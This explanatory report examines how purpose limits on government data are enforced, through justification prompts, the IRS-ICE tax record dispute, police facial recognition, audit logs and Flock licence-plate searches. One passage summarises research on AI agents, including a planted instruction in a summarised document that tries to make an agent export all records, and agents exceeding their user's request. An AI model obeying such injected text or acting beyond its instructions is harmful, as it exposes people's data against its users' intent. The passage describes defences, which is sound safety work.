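The two requests are identical except for the officer's name, and the engine permits both. An auditor using the planning method would not catch Goran either, because looking up the address is a sensible first step for anyone who wants to find Adel.

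A fuller record of events would help the auditor. If the platform also recorded visits, the auditor might notice after a month that Goran had looked up an address and never gone there. Goran could answer that a more urgent case had come in, and the auditor would have to check. The auditor would have stronger evidence if Goran had made a search while Adel was already in the agency's custody. That search would contribute nothing to finding Adel, just as the referral contributed nothing after a clear X-ray. Even then, the conclusion depends on the model's accuracy. If the custody record reached the platform a day late, Goran may honestly have believed that Adel was at large.

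The method also assumes that people plan well. An honest but disorganized officer who runs pointless searches would look like a wrongdoer, and an officer with two aims at once may not fit any single-purpose plan. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their account is limited by how little is understood about how people actually plan. The method is probably most useful for picking out, from thousands of searches, the few that no permitted purpose easily explains, so that a person can ask about them.

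### Asking the user for a reason

A simpler approach is a justification prompt, a screen that asks users to state a reason before they can continue. Police licence-plate systems often have a field for this, and the FBI requires written justifications for some searches of intelligence data.

*Lightweight Purpose Justification Service for Embedded Accountability* (Jagasia and Wee, 2021), a presentation by two members of Palantir's privacy team, describes how the company's software asks users to justify sensitive actions. The customer's governance staff choose which actions are sensitive, such as exporting a dataset or revealing masked data, and write the prompt for each. A user who attempts one sees a reminder of the policy, has to acknowledge it and give a justification, and is told that others can audit the answer. The platform stores the type of action, the user, the data involved, the prompt's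 wording and the justification. Governance staff can then read the justifications alongside the actions and decide whether the purposes were appropriate.

Jagasia and Wee list several benefits, including that the prompt shows users the organisation's policy when they need it. They give no figures on how often a prompt stops anyone or a reviewer rejects a reason. The benefit is still plausible for careless users. An officer about to export ten thousand addresses out of habit may well stop when prompted for a reason.

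A typed reason proves that someone using a particular account entered those words at a particular time, after seeing a particular warning. It doesn't prove that the words were true, because Goran can type "Find the person" as easily as Farah can.

But entering a reason does commit Goran to one explanation, which an auditor can test. Otherwise, he could wait until an auditor asked and then choose whichever permitted purpose best fitted the log. A false entry may also be a disciplinary offence in itself, which is often easier to prove than the misuse. This works only if somebody reads the entries and compares them with what happened next, and a reason such as "case work" is too vague to compare.

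The prompt is even weaker for the director's list, because the agency writes the prompt, employs the reviewers and decides which reasons are good enough. Its officers could truthfully type "director's priority operation" as their reason every time.

### Asking an AI model to judge the reason

In 2026 researchers described systems in which an AI model compares a request with the permitted purposes. This could help reviewers who have too many reasons to read, and a language model can handle a purpose missing from the purpose tree.

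*Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for companies that checks the purpose of a data request. An employee asks a business question in a chat window. An AI agent, a model that can take actions through other software, finds suitable data, works out the purpose from the question and requests access. Before the query runs, a second AI component compares that purpose with the data's terms of use. In one demonstration, an employee who already had access to customer data asked for a file of the top customers "for a luxury email campaign", and the system blocked the query because the terms did not allow marketing.

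In another demonstration, the system answered the question "Who are our top customers?" once the data's owner had approved access. An employee who wanted the email campaign could ask this question instead and paste the answer into a mailing list. The model judged purpose from the wording of the question, so an employee could hide the purpose by not mentioning it. The evaluation also does not show how often the model errs on honest requests. Tonnarelli and colleagues surveyed 16 people who had seen the system at an industry conference or a webinar, and some of them warned against letting language models make security decisions.

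*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses a slightly different danger, that an AI agent does more than its user asked. An agent may hold credentials for reading, exporting and deleting records when the user wants only a summary. The paper's system turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate that lists which kinds of action are allowed and on which records. The system hides all other tools from the agent and checks each proposed action against the certificate. If a document the agent is summarising contains a planted instruction to export all records, the export fails, because only the user's own message can authorise actions.

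Across test runs with real AI models, the system let no unsafe action run to completion. It accepted some proposals that exceeded the request, at rates of 9% to 27%, but only as drafts that it never executed. These results are encouraging for keeping an agent to its instructions, but they are little evidence about purpose limitation, because the certificate starts from the user's request. If Goran asks for Adel's address, an agent that fetches it has stayed within its instructions. Zhu and Wang define intent as what the request expresses and set aside the user's "unobservable mental state". Their check also runs before each action, so it cannot stop Goran from passing the address on afterwards.

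*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that guardrails which judge an agent's actions one run at a time cannot fully enforce a purpose limit, because some rules concern the difference between runs. Schneider gave the same reason for monitors in general. Suppose the agency's AI agent may read health notes to arrange medical transport, but not to decide whom officers should visit first. The agent is allowed to read the notes and to draw up a list of visits, so an inspector could not tell from any single action whether the notes influenced the order of the list. The inspector would have to run the agent again with different notes and see whether the order changed.

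An inspector can have software repeat a task many times with altered data, which isn't possible with a person's past work. For tasks that an agent carries out from beginning to end, this kind of testing might give better evidence about purpose than any log of human searches, provided the agency allows it.

### When senior officials change the purpose

Everything above assumes that the permitted purpose stays fixed while officers depart from it. In the US dispute over tax records, the pressure to change the purpose came from the top of government.

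Congress closed tax records to other agencies in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to harass people on its "enemies list". One exception lets an agency obtain certain information for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax, and use it only for that purpose. Arresting and deporting someone for being in the country unlawfully is normally a civil matter, which the exception does not cover.

The reasons ICE gave the IRS for its requests changed over a few months in 2025, according to Judge Indira Talwani's Massachusetts ruling in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (Talwani, 2026). In February, ICE asked for help locating about 700,000 people under final removal orders. At the time, the IRS manual stated that the agency could not honour requests for addresses alone. The two agencies signed their data-sharing agreement on 7 April, and ten days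 later the IRS removed that statement from the manual.

On 5 June ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of its "full alien population" of 7.6 million people. It cited the crime of improper entry, but described the "primary goal" as enriching its data with recent addresses. The IRS refused. On 24 June ICE submitted 7.3 million names, and the IRS listed what was missing from the request, including a specific reason and a promise to use the addresses solely for criminal matters. Three days later ICE asked for about 1.28 million addresses, and the IRS found that the request substantially complied.

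The exchange resembles a justification prompt, with agencies in place of officers. The reviewer rejected two answers, explained what an acceptable answer would contain, and received one within days. A court later found that the accepted request still lacked a specific reason for each person.

The reviewer changed as well. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the official who had overseen the refusals in June was also due to review the final request, but Treasury officials told IRS staff to take it to a different official, who approved it the same day. ICE's request and its reviewer had both changed, while the statute stayed the same. A purpose check that depends on a person's judgement is not secure if that person can be replaced.

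ICE then received about 47,000 addresses. An ICE official told Talwani's court that the data was on one system architect's government computer. Before ICE moved it into its main databases, the official said, developers would make sure it was "properly tagged and identified as IRS data, marked restricted", and reserved for criminal investigations. ICE, the agency bound by the limit, was offering the court purpose-based access control as a safeguard.

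Talwani did not think it could work, because the same ICE officer handles both criminal and civil enforcement, often in the same investigation. The officer gathers evidence and only then decides whether to recommend prosecution or pursue civil removal. Talwani wrote that the court "fails to understand how an ERO officer could segregate the data" (ERO is ICE's enforcement and removal branch). An officer might open an address under the tag "criminal investigation", find too little evidence for a prosecution, and make a civil arrest there the next day. The declared purpose would have been true when the officer declared it, but the officer would still know the address afterwards.

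In February 2026 Talwani barred ICE from viewing, copying, using or relying on the data while the case continued. The order is much easier to enforce in software than the statute, because a platform can deny every request for a dataset without knowing anyone's purpose. But the order also blocks uses that might have been lawful. A court can accept that for a time, but a permanent ban would be unworkable for an agency that needs the data for real investigations.

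The courts have not agreed on whether the new use is itself unlawful. The Congressional Research Service reports that in February 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington found the agreement probably lawful on its face. The court read the statute as letting the IRS disclose addresses in response to a complete request, and found nothing in the text that forbids doing so on a mass scale. Its September decision to uphold the injunction concerned the procedure the IRS had followed, not the agreement itself. Judge Cornelia Pillard, quoted by Raymond, responded to the government's complaint that the injunction hindered law enforcement: "But that's a gripe with Congress, not the court." The appeal against Talwani's order went to a different court. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that judges there suggested at an October hearing that the government's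 reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

Pillard's remark points to the limit of any purpose tag. If Congress amended the statute to allow civil immigration enforcement, an administrator would add one entry to the allowed list, and the platform would release the addresses for the use the tag had been there to prevent. The software would be working as designed, because its job is to apply the current rule, but it would not protect people who had filed tax returns under the earlier confidentiality rules.

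### When the statute itself goes too far

In some countries, the constitution limits how far lawmakers may widen the purposes for which data is used. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied such a limit on 16 February 2023 in a judgment on automated data analysis by the police. The state of Hesse had passed a law that let its police link and search data from many sources on a platform built with Palantir software, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. Both laws allowed analysis to prevent serious crimes before there was any concrete danger.

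Under the court's case law, the police may generally keep using data for the same task and to protect the same interests for which they collected it. They may usually reuse it for a new purpose only if the constitution would let them collect it again for that purpose by similarly intrusive means.

The court also held that automated analysis interferes with privacy in its own right, beyond the original collection, because linking many harmless records can produce new and intimate knowledge about a person. How serious the interference is depends on which data and methods the police may use. The two laws set few limits on either, so data about witnesses and victims could end up in the analysis. The legal threshold for starting an analysis was also too low for so serious an interference. The court struck down Hamburg's provision but let Hesse's stand under stricter conditions until the end of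 September 2023, so that the state could write a new one.

A tagging system can record that the police collected a phone number from a witness to a burglary and block that number from searches made for a different purpose. But the court objected that the statute itself permitted too much. Even if engineers in Hesse had translated the statute into purpose tags without error, the system would have allowed unconstitutional analyses and logged them all as authorised.

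## Facial recognition: limits on what happens outside the software

Goran's search for Adel looked normal on the platform, and the harm came afterwards, when Goran passed the address to a friend. Police use of facial recognition often raises the same problem, because the rules mostly concern what officers do before or after the search. A rule may forbid an arrest on a match alone, allow searches only for serious crimes, or bar a city's police from using the technology at all. Arrests happen outside the face-search system, so no control in that system can enforce a rule about them.

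### Candidates, scores and thresholds

A face search starts with a probe image, the photo of the unknown person. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with lists made earlier from the stored photos, and gives each stored photo a similarity score. It then ranks the photos by score and shows the officer the top few, called candidates.

A threshold is the minimum score a face needs to appear on that list. Suppose the three closest faces score 93, 86 and 71. With no threshold, the officer sees all three. With a threshold of 80 the officer sees two, and with a threshold of 99, none. *About-Face*, by the US watchdog group POGO, calls a list with no threshold an "unrestricted candidate list".

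Such a list always has someone at the top, even when the person in the probe image isn't in the database. A score of 93 doesn't mean a 93% chance that the two photos show the same person. The chance depends partly on how many faces the software compared, since a larger database contains more lookalikes.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. It found 28 incorrect matches, according to Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. That is roughly one false match in every 480,000 comparisons, but because each search made 25,000 comparisons, about one search in nineteen returned a false match. At the same rate, a single search of 40 million photos, the size of one FBI database, would produce more than 80 false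 matches. Newer software makes fewer errors, though some databases now hold hundreds of millions of images.

Raising the threshold removes false matches but also true ones, especially when the probe image is a blurred frame from a shop camera. A single threshold may also protect some people less than others. The US standards institute NIST reported in 2019 that the accuracy of many algorithms varied widely with race, sex and age, although for a few algorithms NIST could not detect a difference in false matches between groups.

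### The threshold that Amazon recommended

Wood, writing for Amazon, replied to the ACLU that Rekognition's default threshold of 80% suited general uses and that police should use 99% or more. Amazon later repeated the advice in a statement quoted by Gizmodo and added that police should treat a match as only one part of an investigation.

The only police customer known at the time was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. Business Insider quoted the office's spokesperson as saying, "we do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". According to POGO, Amazon had worked with the office to develop its system, which returned an unrestricted list.

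The sheriff's office broke no legal limit by ignoring the threshold, because Amazon had only recommended it. An unrestricted list can be defensible if a trained examiner studies each candidate and is willing to reject them all. But more than 150 officers at the office ran over a thousand searches in one year, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. Some of the probe images were drawings of suspects. A drawing would probably seldom score 99 against a photograph, so a compulsory threshold might have ended that practice without any rule about sketches.

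### Searches through another agency

In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition. According to Biometric Update, The Washington Post later found that the city's officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them. Some requests went to a regional intelligence centre and others to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which also has a ban, recorded 13 requests to a neighbouring department.

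No setting in a San Francisco police system could have stopped this, because the searches ran on someone else's system. In Daly City, the person running the search was presumably an authorised user with a photo of a suspect. The search was improper because of who had asked for it, perhaps by email or phone.

Five searches in about five years is still far fewer than Washington County's thousand in one year, so the ban may have prevented many searches. The true number could be higher than five, though. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

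A police department that runs facial recognition searches for other agencies can require them to identify who is requesting each search. Detroit's rules, adopted in 2024, require an outside agency to have a formal agreement with the city's police and to give the requester's name and a case number. The search must also be for a purpose that Detroit allows its own officers. But the agency does not have to say whether its own city permits the search, so an officer from a city with a ban could meet every requirement honestly and still get a result.

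### Agencies that did not know what their staff used

For *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), GAO, the congressional auditor, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used, in criminal investigations, systems owned by states, cities or companies. A more basic problem was that 13 of those 14 agencies had no means of tracking which systems their employees used.

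One agency told GAO that its employees used no such systems. It then polled its employees and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one such system. The tax agency's criminal investigators said they did not track use because they did not own the technology, and the Postal Inspection Service said that a system's owner was responsible for governing its use. But the owner may know little about the legal limits on an agency that borrows the system.

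Agencies could also easily borrow other organisations' systems. Ten had used commercial services on free trials, which need no purchase that a manager might notice. The US Park Police once asked a state agency to help identify a dead person, and the agency ran the search on its own free trial with a company. Although that use seems harmless, controls on a Park Police system would have had no effect on either of the two other organisations the photo passed through.

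By March 2026, 11 of the 13 agencies had introduced a way to track the systems. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the firearms bureau, ATF, had not, and both said they were waiting for a Justice Department policy that was on hold.

Training was just as patchy. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven agencies that used commercial or nonprofit services. Six had run a total of about 60,000 searches before they required any training. FBI officials had told the bureau's ethics and privacy reviewers that certain staff had to take training for one service, but the bureau only recommended it. Of the 196 FBI staff who had used that service, 10 had completed facial recognition training.

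Software can help enforce training requirements because it can check whether someone has finished a course. In 2024 ICE's investigative branch began limiting accounts with the face-search company Clearview AI to staff who had completed the training. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023.

### Arrests on a match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his wife and young daughters, for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop. A face search had wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to blurry security footage. He spent 30 hours in custody, according to Metro Times.

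His lawyers argued in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) that the detective never checked where Williams was during the theft. He had been driving home from work outside the city. Detroit's police chief at the time called the detective's work "clearly sloppy, sloppy".

The police also had a witness who had picked Williams out of a set of photos. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains why this added so little. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the footage, and a witness who then looks through six photos for that man will tend to choose the one who resembles him most. The witness's choice was therefore not independent of the software's match, since both rested on the same resemblance.

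In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a similar lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. No court has yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges, but if he did, the department had a sound written rule and no means of making him follow it.

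A Tennessee woman is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million after US marshals arrested her in July 2025 (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). Her complaint says that the police treated a face match as sufficient grounds for arrest and had no other evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). Another wrongful arrest suit, in Reno, Nevada, concerns police reliance on a private security system (Burt, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, 2026). A police department has even less control over the settings of such a system than over the settings of software from its own supplier.

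CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. This count includes only known cases, and calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many mistakes never came to light. The cases do show that the failure recurs in departments with different software and rules.

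### What Detroit changed

Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid $300,000 (White, 2024) and agreed to new rules, which the court attached to its *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The police had already adopted a policy that a match was only a tip and needed three sign-offs, according to *It didn't make sense at all* (Michigan Public, 2024). The settlement added much more detail about what has to happen between the match and the arrest.

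A detective who wants a search now sends the photo to a separate intelligence unit, with the incident number and the type of crime. The unit must refuse unless the crime is a homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or serious home invasion. It would have had to refuse a search in the Williams case, which was about shoplifting. If a search produces a likely candidate, a second examiner and a supervisor must agree before the detective receives a name.

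The unit's report must describe any defects in the probe image and state how many other photos of the candidate are in the database. If the database holds eight photos of the same person and the search returned only one, the match may well be a fluke, which a defence lawyer would want to know.

The detective then needs independent evidence before holding a photo lineup. A match and a lineup together are never enough for an arrest. Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. If anyone is charged in the case, the prosecutor receives the forms.

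A policy engine could check the type of crime, the training and the sign-offs, but not the most important rule, which requires independent and reliable evidence. Deciding whether evidence meets that standard takes judgement, and most of the evidence is outside the face-search system. Detroit gave that job to people, several of whom work outside the detective's unit. The police must also report their searches every week to a civilian board outside the department, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Until then, the department may not weaken the rules and must show the ACLU any change it proposes.

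The ACLU still prefers a ban. In the ACLU of Michigan's announcement of the settlement, ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler called bans the most effective way to avoid abuses and cited San Francisco's as an example. A ban is easier to state than Detroit's rules and requires no judgement about evidence. But San Francisco's officers got round their ban by asking a neighbouring agency to run searches, and a ban leaves no examiner, form or supervisor in place for searches that happen anyway.

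### A real case number for a private search

Clearview AI sells police a tool for searching billions of images collected from the internet. According to ID Tech, officers must enter a case number before each search. This is a narrower kind of justification prompt, and a case number should be easier to check than a typed reason.

An officer in Evansville, Indiana, ran private searches by entering the number of a real case. According to the police chief's statement, *EPD Chief Phillip Smith Accepts Officer Resignation for Misconduct* (Evansville Police Department, 2024), the department found out in March 2024, when it checked how much each officer used Clearview to decide how many licences to renew. He had run far more searches than his workload could explain. Most of his images came from social media, whereas real investigations mostly use live or security camera images.

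The officer resigned in June, after a 21-day unpaid suspension. Kennedy (2024) reports that some of the people he searched for had asked him to run their photos, while others knew nothing about it. The department renewed its licences and promised quarterly audits.

The prompt did not prevent the misuse, but it left a record that helped prove it. The discovery depended a good deal on luck, because the department happened to be checking its bill, and also on the department wanting to catch him.

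### Mobile Fortify

Agents of ICE and of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use the phone app Mobile Fortify on US streets to run searches that the agencies themselves want. An agent points the phone's camera at someone, and the app searches government databases and returns biographical details and whether the person has a removal order, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). Cox also reports that the app has made mistakes and that agents have used it on American citizens. Techdirt's critical commentary *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) describes the technology as a repurposed border tool.

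Each scan involves two legal questions. The first, which arises before the scan, is whether the agent had reasonable suspicion to stop the person. The app cannot tell, because it receives an image of a face, which contains no information about the reason for the stop. Requiring the agent to enter a justification would help little, because the agency that wants the scans would also judge the answers.

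The second question is what an agent may do with the app's answer. If the app wrongly returns the name of someone with a removal order, the person stopped may have a passport at home that would show the mistake, but the app can't make the agent wait for it. The agent is probably under more pressure to trust the app than a detective in Detroit, because the detective has days to look for other evidence and the agent has a few minutes.

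ICE has planned a second app, for local police. According to an internal document Cox obtained, it would let potentially more than a thousand agencies check people's immigration status against hundreds of millions of images. Wessler objected that the system is known to produce false matches, keeps people's data for 15 years and draws local police into immigration decisions they have no training for. Two weeks later, Anderson reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) that the technology had spread to local forces.

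Detroit's rules forbid officers to use facial recognition on mobile devices or to assess immigration status. An officer who used a federal facial recognition app on a phone to check someone's immigration status would break both rules. The search would bypass the examiners, forms and sign-offs that Detroit requires for its own system, and that system's log would not record it.

### What a supplier can make compulsory

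None of this makes product design pointless. The cases suggest three features that a supplier could build in and refuse to switch off.

| Feature | What the supplier can make compulsory | What stays outside the software |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The system withholds every candidate below a set score | Whether officers investigate the candidates who remain |
| Case number | No search runs until the officer enters one | Whether the photo belongs to that case |
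| "Lead only" label | Every result carries the warning | Whether anyone finds other evidence before an arrest |

A fixed threshold is the strongest of these, because the officer never sees the weak candidates and so cannot act on them. It also removes some real offenders from the list, which a department with a serious crime to solve will resent.

The case number is more useful if the software can check it against the department's case files, to confirm that the case exists, belongs to this officer and concerns a permitted type of crime. The software could also stop after, say, twenty searches on one number, which might have exposed the Evansville officer sooner. A supplier can offer the link to the case files, but the department must help connect it and decides what goes into the files.

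A label alone changes little if its only reader is a detective who already believes the match. Detroit makes its label more useful by requiring the detective to attach the report to any warrant request, so that others read the warning before an arrest. A supplier could help by printing the warning on every page of the report and hiding a candidate's name until a second examiner has recorded a separate comparison. But a supplier cannot make a detective give the report to a judge; that takes a court rule or a policy like Detroit's.

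A supplier's control over these settings depends on where the search runs. Clearview stores the images itself, so every search goes through the company, and a police department cannot remove a required field. A department that runs the software on its own computers, against its own arrest photos, may be able to change the threshold without telling anyone. A supplier's strict settings also apply only to its own product. If a rival offers an unrestricted list and a free trial, an officer who dislikes the threshold can upload the same photo there.

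## Audit logs: recording use so that someone can check it

The Evansville officer got past Clearview's prompt by typing real case numbers, but he could not keep his searches out of the usage records. Such records, called audit logs, show who did what in a system and when. Their value depends on what each entry contains and who reads it.

### What an entry can and cannot answer

In the invented agency, a useful entry for Goran's search might look like this:

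```
time       4 March, 09:12
user       Goran, removal officer
action     view address
query      name = "Adel"
returned   1 record (no. 55120)
reason     "Find the person"
approval   supervisor's account, 09:03
```

If Adel later complains of harassment, an investigator can list everyone who opened record 55120. The "returned" line matters because a query for one street might bring back three records or four hundred, and repeating the query a year later may give a different number.

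The entry does not show that Goran sent the address to a friend, or even that Goran ran the search. If someone else uses an officer's login, the log still names that officer. The digital rights group EFF reports that some local police have lent federal immigration authorities their logins for a licence-plate database.

### Chained hashes

An official who wants to hide a search may try to delete its entry. To make this evident, engineers give each entry a hash, a short code that the software computes from the entry and from the previous entry's hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version with three-digit codes works in a similar way. Suppose the platform turns each entry into a number and applies this rule:

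```
hash = last three digits of (7 × previous hash + entry number)
```

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Farah views Adel's address | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. Goran views Adel's address | 587 | 7 × 412 + 587 = 3,471 | 471 |
| 3. Farah exports a list of visits | 230 | 7 × 471 + 230 = 3,527 | 527 |

If a technician deletes entry 2, entry 3 follows directly after entry 1. Its hash should be 114, because 7 × 412 + 230 = 3,114, which ends in 114, but the log still has 527. Anyone who repeats the sums will notice. Altering entry 2 would also break the chain, unless the new version had the same hash. A forger could easily invent such an entry with three-digit hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

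The technician could also recompute every later hash, so that the shortened log ended in 114. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, 527, could then detect the deletion. The agency therefore needs to send its latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as a court or a regulator. The outsider learns nothing about the searches from the hash. If the director controls every copy, the chain does not protect against tampering by the director.

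An intact chain shows that nobody changed the entries after the system wrote them, but not that the system wrote an entry for every action. If the technician reads Adel's address straight from the database, the system writes no entry and the sums are still correct. An inspector can look for such gaps by comparing the log with a record from a separate system, such as the database's count of the addresses it released.

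### Duties to keep logs

In the European Union, Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to make police forces keep a log whenever they collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in automated systems. When someone consults or discloses data, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who did it and who received the data. The police must give the logs to the data protection authority on request. Some older systems had extra time to comply, but the last possible extension ended in May 2026.

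The directive does not require a typed reason. Its preamble suggests that the justification can be inferred from who the user is, so Goran's job in the removal unit might be enough justification.

The United States has no federal law on police licence-plate readers. California requires a record of each search with the date and time, the plate or other search terms, the username and the purpose. But a law can require a log without requiring anyone to review it. Thirteen states require police departments to audit their officers' plate searches, according to a count by New York University researchers reported in *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation.

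### Why most alerts are false

Reading a million entries at one a minute would take one person about nine years of full-time work. Agencies therefore use software that flags unusual searches for a person to review. Suppose that 0.1% of a million searches are improper, and that the software flags 80% of the improper ones and 1% of the proper ones:

| | Improper searches | Proper searches | Total |
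|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |

Only 800 of the 10,790 alerts, or about 7%, point to improper searches. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take one reviewer a year to check, and the reviewer would clear about twelve honest searches for every improper one. After dismissing a dozen alerts, the reviewer may well dismiss the next without much thought. Someone would also have to check a sample of the unflagged searches to find any of the 200 improper ones that raised no alert.

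Catching more improper searches would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, which would be 9% even if the software caught all 1,000. Flagging fewer proper searches would raise it far more, because there are so many of them. If the software flagged only 0.1% of proper searches, there would be 999 false alerts, and about 44% of all alerts would be real.

A reviewer can also count alerts by officer. At the original rates, an honest officer who ran 200 searches a month would set off about two alerts. An officer who also ran 50 searches to stalk someone would set off about 40 more. This comparison assumes that false alerts are equally likely for every officer, which may not be true. For example, software that treats night-time searches as suspicious will repeatedly flag honest officers who work nights.

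The method is also much better at detecting misuse by a single officer than misuse by the whole agency. If the director of the invented agency orders all staff to work through an unlawful list, searches on that list become the normal pattern, and an officer who refuses may be the outlier.

### Minnesota's driver records in 2013

A case from before the current AI tools illustrates how much suspected and proven misuse can differ. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement’s Use of State Databases* (2013) examined how police used the state's driver records. In fiscal year 2012, more than 11,000 law enforcement staff looked up over 1.4 million people through one website. State investigations that year found that 88 of these staff had misused the data.

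The auditors then searched the log for odd patterns. Over half of the users had looked up people with their own name or surname, or had looked up a disproportionate number of people of one sex. Some of these searches may have been legitimate, since an officer called Johnson in Minnesota will have good reasons to look up many other Johnsons. The Minnesota Legislative Audit Commission's *Minutes* (2013) record that nobody had determined whether these searches were for work or were misuse.

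A narrower test produced a list short enough to investigate. It selected users with more than 500 lookups in a month, or with at least 70% of their lookups on people of one sex. According to CBS News' *Auditor Says Minn. Police's Data Use Has Problems*, the auditors called 79 users "very suspicious" and passed their names to the state's licensing division.

The state had kept the log but done little to monitor it. The public safety commissioner told legislators that her department did not identify misuse itself but asked the officer's own agency to look into it. The auditors agreed that police chiefs were best placed to monitor their staff, because chiefs know who was on duty and what each person was working on. When someone did check the log, it could be decisive. The legislative auditor said it had provided the evidence to dismiss and charge a state employee. CBS News reports that the employee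 had looked up thousands of people, 90% of them women.

By April 2014, Minnesota had introduced random audits, a tool that searched for unusual patterns, and a prompt for users to state their purpose when looking up driver photos, according to an update by the state's Office of the Legislative Auditor. The Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016) reports that the state later disclosed only a handful of cases in which police employees were disciplined for database misuse between 2013 and 2015. That low number could mean that officers became more careful or that reviewers pursued few of them.

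### Flock's network and its many logs

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. It has more than 120,000 cameras in the United States and about 140,000 active users. A police department can give other agencies access to its cameras, so one officer's search, which requires no warrant, may cover thousands of local networks.

According to the ACLU of Oregon, each search leaves an entry with the officer's own agency and with every agency whose cameras it covered. *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes these records, describes two kinds of log. An agency's own log lists its officers' names, the plates they searched and the case numbers, while a network log covers searches by outside agencies. Residents and journalists can request both under public records laws, so a network log from one small town may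 reveal searches by police across the country.

Immigration searches became public in 2025 after researchers obtained the network log of the police in Danville, Illinois, and shared it with reporters. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counts more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. Officers typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE+ERO". ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, so no restriction on an ICE account could have prevented these searches.

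EFF collected a much larger set of logs, covering over 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. Some of these searches concerned real crimes, including threats against protesters. They were a tiny share of the total, but EFF could count only the searches in which an officer had mentioned a protest. EFF also found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyping terms for Romani people as search reasons, often without naming a suspected crime. Officers would probably have worded these entries differently if they had expected the public to read them.

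Many log entries contained almost no information. About 20% of the searches in EFF's set had a vague reason such as "investigation" or "query". A local campaign group cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer says that in Joplin, Missouri, 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case.

### The abortion search in Texas

In May 2025 a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, ran two Flock searches for a woman's car. The logged reason for both was "had an abortion, search for female". EFF reports that the first search covered a week of data from 17,684 cameras and the second covered a month of data from 83,345. Some of the cameras were in Illinois and Washington state, which protect access to abortion.

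The sheriff said that the woman's family had feared for her safety. Flock repeated this account and called the critical coverage misleading. EFF then obtained police files that described a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus". Deputies had asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, and the prosecutors had told them they could not. In a report dated almost a month after the searches, when the case was already in the news, the sergeant wrote that the aim had been to check on the welfare of the woman and her children.

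The log exposed the searches, but only the lead detective's sworn affidavit showed what the deputies were investigating. Both log entries included the investigation's real case number, so a rule requiring a case number would not have blocked the searches.

### Filters and fixed menus

Flock responded by trying to control what officers could enter in the reason field. In June 2025 it introduced a tool to block impermissible searches, such as abortion-related searches of cameras in Illinois. According to the ACLU of South Dakota, officers soon found that the system would accept "investigation", or even "hehehe", as a reason.

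Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) describes a later version. If an officer gives a reason associated with immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search leaves out every network that has switched the filter on. Flock applies the filter automatically in states whose laws clearly prohibit such searches. This will stop an officer who doesn't know another state's law from making a prohibited search there, which is useful in a national network.

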